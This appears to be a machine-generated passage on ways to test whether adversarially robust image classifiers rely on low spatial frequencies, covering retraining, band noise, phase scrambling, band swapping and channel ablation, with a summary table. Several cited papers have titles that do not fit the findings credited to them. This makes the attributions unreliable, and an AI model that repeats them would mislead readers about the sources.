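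To test the claim about the twins, one would retrain each network by its original method on images without the low band. If the robust network regains its clean and robust accuracy, robust classification doesn't require low frequencies. The original robust network may still have used them, because the retrained one can learn a substitute. Retraining therefore measures what can be learned from the images more than what the original network used. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) illustrates this with networks trained on increasingly low-passed images. Their accuracy fell much more slowly for photographs of house numbers than for CIFAR-10.

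Masks that differ from image to image cause another problem, because the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) says that a later method, ROAD, addressed this. Removing the same band from every image avoids the problem, but the single-image frequency masks described earlier do not. The paper's own method regenerates the input instead of retraining, and uses random deletions of the same number of items as a control.

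A good score after retraining also doesn't prove that a map is informative about the network. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, but when Song and colleagues blurred existing maps and repeated the test, the blurred maps scored better than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD.

The same kind of map can also be more accurate for a robust network than for a naturally trained one. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used retraining to test whether the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful than those with the smallest. Robust networks did considerably better on this test than natural ones, and larger perturbation budgets in training increased the difference. A method that has passed on robust models therefore needs a separate test on natural ones before anyone compares their maps.

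### Noise and scrambled phases

Adding noise to a frequency band makes its content harder to use without removing it. If the robust twin relies on low frequencies, low-frequency noise should harm it more than high-frequency noise of the same power. The natural twin should show a different pattern. If both networks lose accuracy in the same proportions across the bands, the claimed contrast between them is missing.

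However, adding noise to the bands can rank them differently than removing them does, even for a linear classifier, because the classifier's removal scores depend on how much of each band the image contains, while its response to added noise does not.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the best ranking of features in a linear model depends on how the test removes them. Ranking by weight times input is best if the test sets removed features to zero, while ranking by weight alone is best if it adds random noise between 0 and 1. They also compared eleven replacements for removed pixels on a ResNet-50, including scrambled phases and scrambled amplitudes, and found that the ranking of explanation methods depended strongly on the replacement. Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training data.

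A noise test should cover the whole spectrum. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), noise near the highest frequency lowered an ordinary ImageNet network's score by 29.6 points and a specially trained network's by 12.2. The gap between them was smaller in the lower half of the spectrum. A test at high frequencies alone would have made the second network seem much less sensitive to noise in general.

The results also depend on how the images are prepared. Subramanian and colleagues lowered the contrast before adding noise, so that strong noise wouldn't push pixels beyond black or white. When they skipped the usual rescaling of pixel values, only 20 of their 76 networks exceeded 50% accuracy, even on images without noise. They also note that noise and filtering give different results in people, so the two tests can disagree without either being faulty.

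Phase scrambling, which Shao and colleagues used during training, can also test a trained network. If scrambling the low band barely lowers the robust twin's accuracy, the twin doesn't rely on the positions of the low-frequency waves, though it could still use their amplitudes, as a stripe detector would. If accuracy falls, the cause may again be only that scrambled images are unlike the training images.

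Another option is to replace a band with the same band from a different photograph, which keeps its contents realistic. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) combined this with retraining. A ResNet-18 learned its training images well with either low or high frequencies left intact, but it did well on new images only when the low frequencies were intact. The borrowed band may contain features of the wrong category, so this method can push a network toward a wrong answer as well as remove information.

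### The same answer by a different route

A network can give the right answer on a filtered image by using features that played little part in its answer on the full image. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed that ordinary tests miss this. They optimised maps directly for the insertion score, which is high when a network becomes confident after seeing only the top-ranked pixels. They then found the internal channels that supported the network's answer on the original image, switched them off, and calculated

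$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with these channels off}}{\text{insertion score with all channels on}}.$$

In convolutional networks, the optimised maps kept about 79–82% of their score, so most of the confidence they produced didn't depend on the channels behind the original answer. After optimisation, the network predicted the target category even for some all-black inputs.

When a frequency mask is fitted to preserve a network's answer, the network may reach that answer in a different way than it does on the full image. To test this in the adversarially robust network, one could switch off the channels that support its answers on full images and measure its accuracy on low-passed images. If switching them off hardly changes that accuracy, the network classifies low-passed images in a different way, and its success on them is little evidence of how it classifies ordinary photographs.

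The table lists what each check rules out when the claim passes it.

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched twins, several runs | Differences due to architecture, data or chance | Whether the weights describe how either network behaves |
| Natural network with equally low clean accuracy | Low accuracy as the cause of the difference | Other effects of adversarial training |
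| Randomised weights or labels | A map that comes only from the photographs or the architecture | Whether a map that changes is correct |
| Network with known reliance | A procedure that misses an obvious dependence | Whether the procedure works when bands are redundant |
| Replaced gates | Gates that have no effect on the answers | Whether the harm comes only from a mismatch with later weights |
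| Replaced gates, later layers retrained | A mismatch as the only cause of harm | What the original network used |
| Removal in order of weight, against random and energy orders | A ranking no better than one that ignores the network | Whether accuracy fell because the images were unfamiliar |
| Retraining after removal | Unfamiliar images as the only cause of the fall | Whether the original network used the band |
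| Noise in one band | Insensitivity to changes in the band | Whether the network uses what photographs contain there |
| Phase scrambling | Lost energy as the cause of the fall | Use of amplitudes alone; unfamiliar images |
| Switching off the original answer's channels | Success on filtered images by a different route | Which visual features those channels detect |
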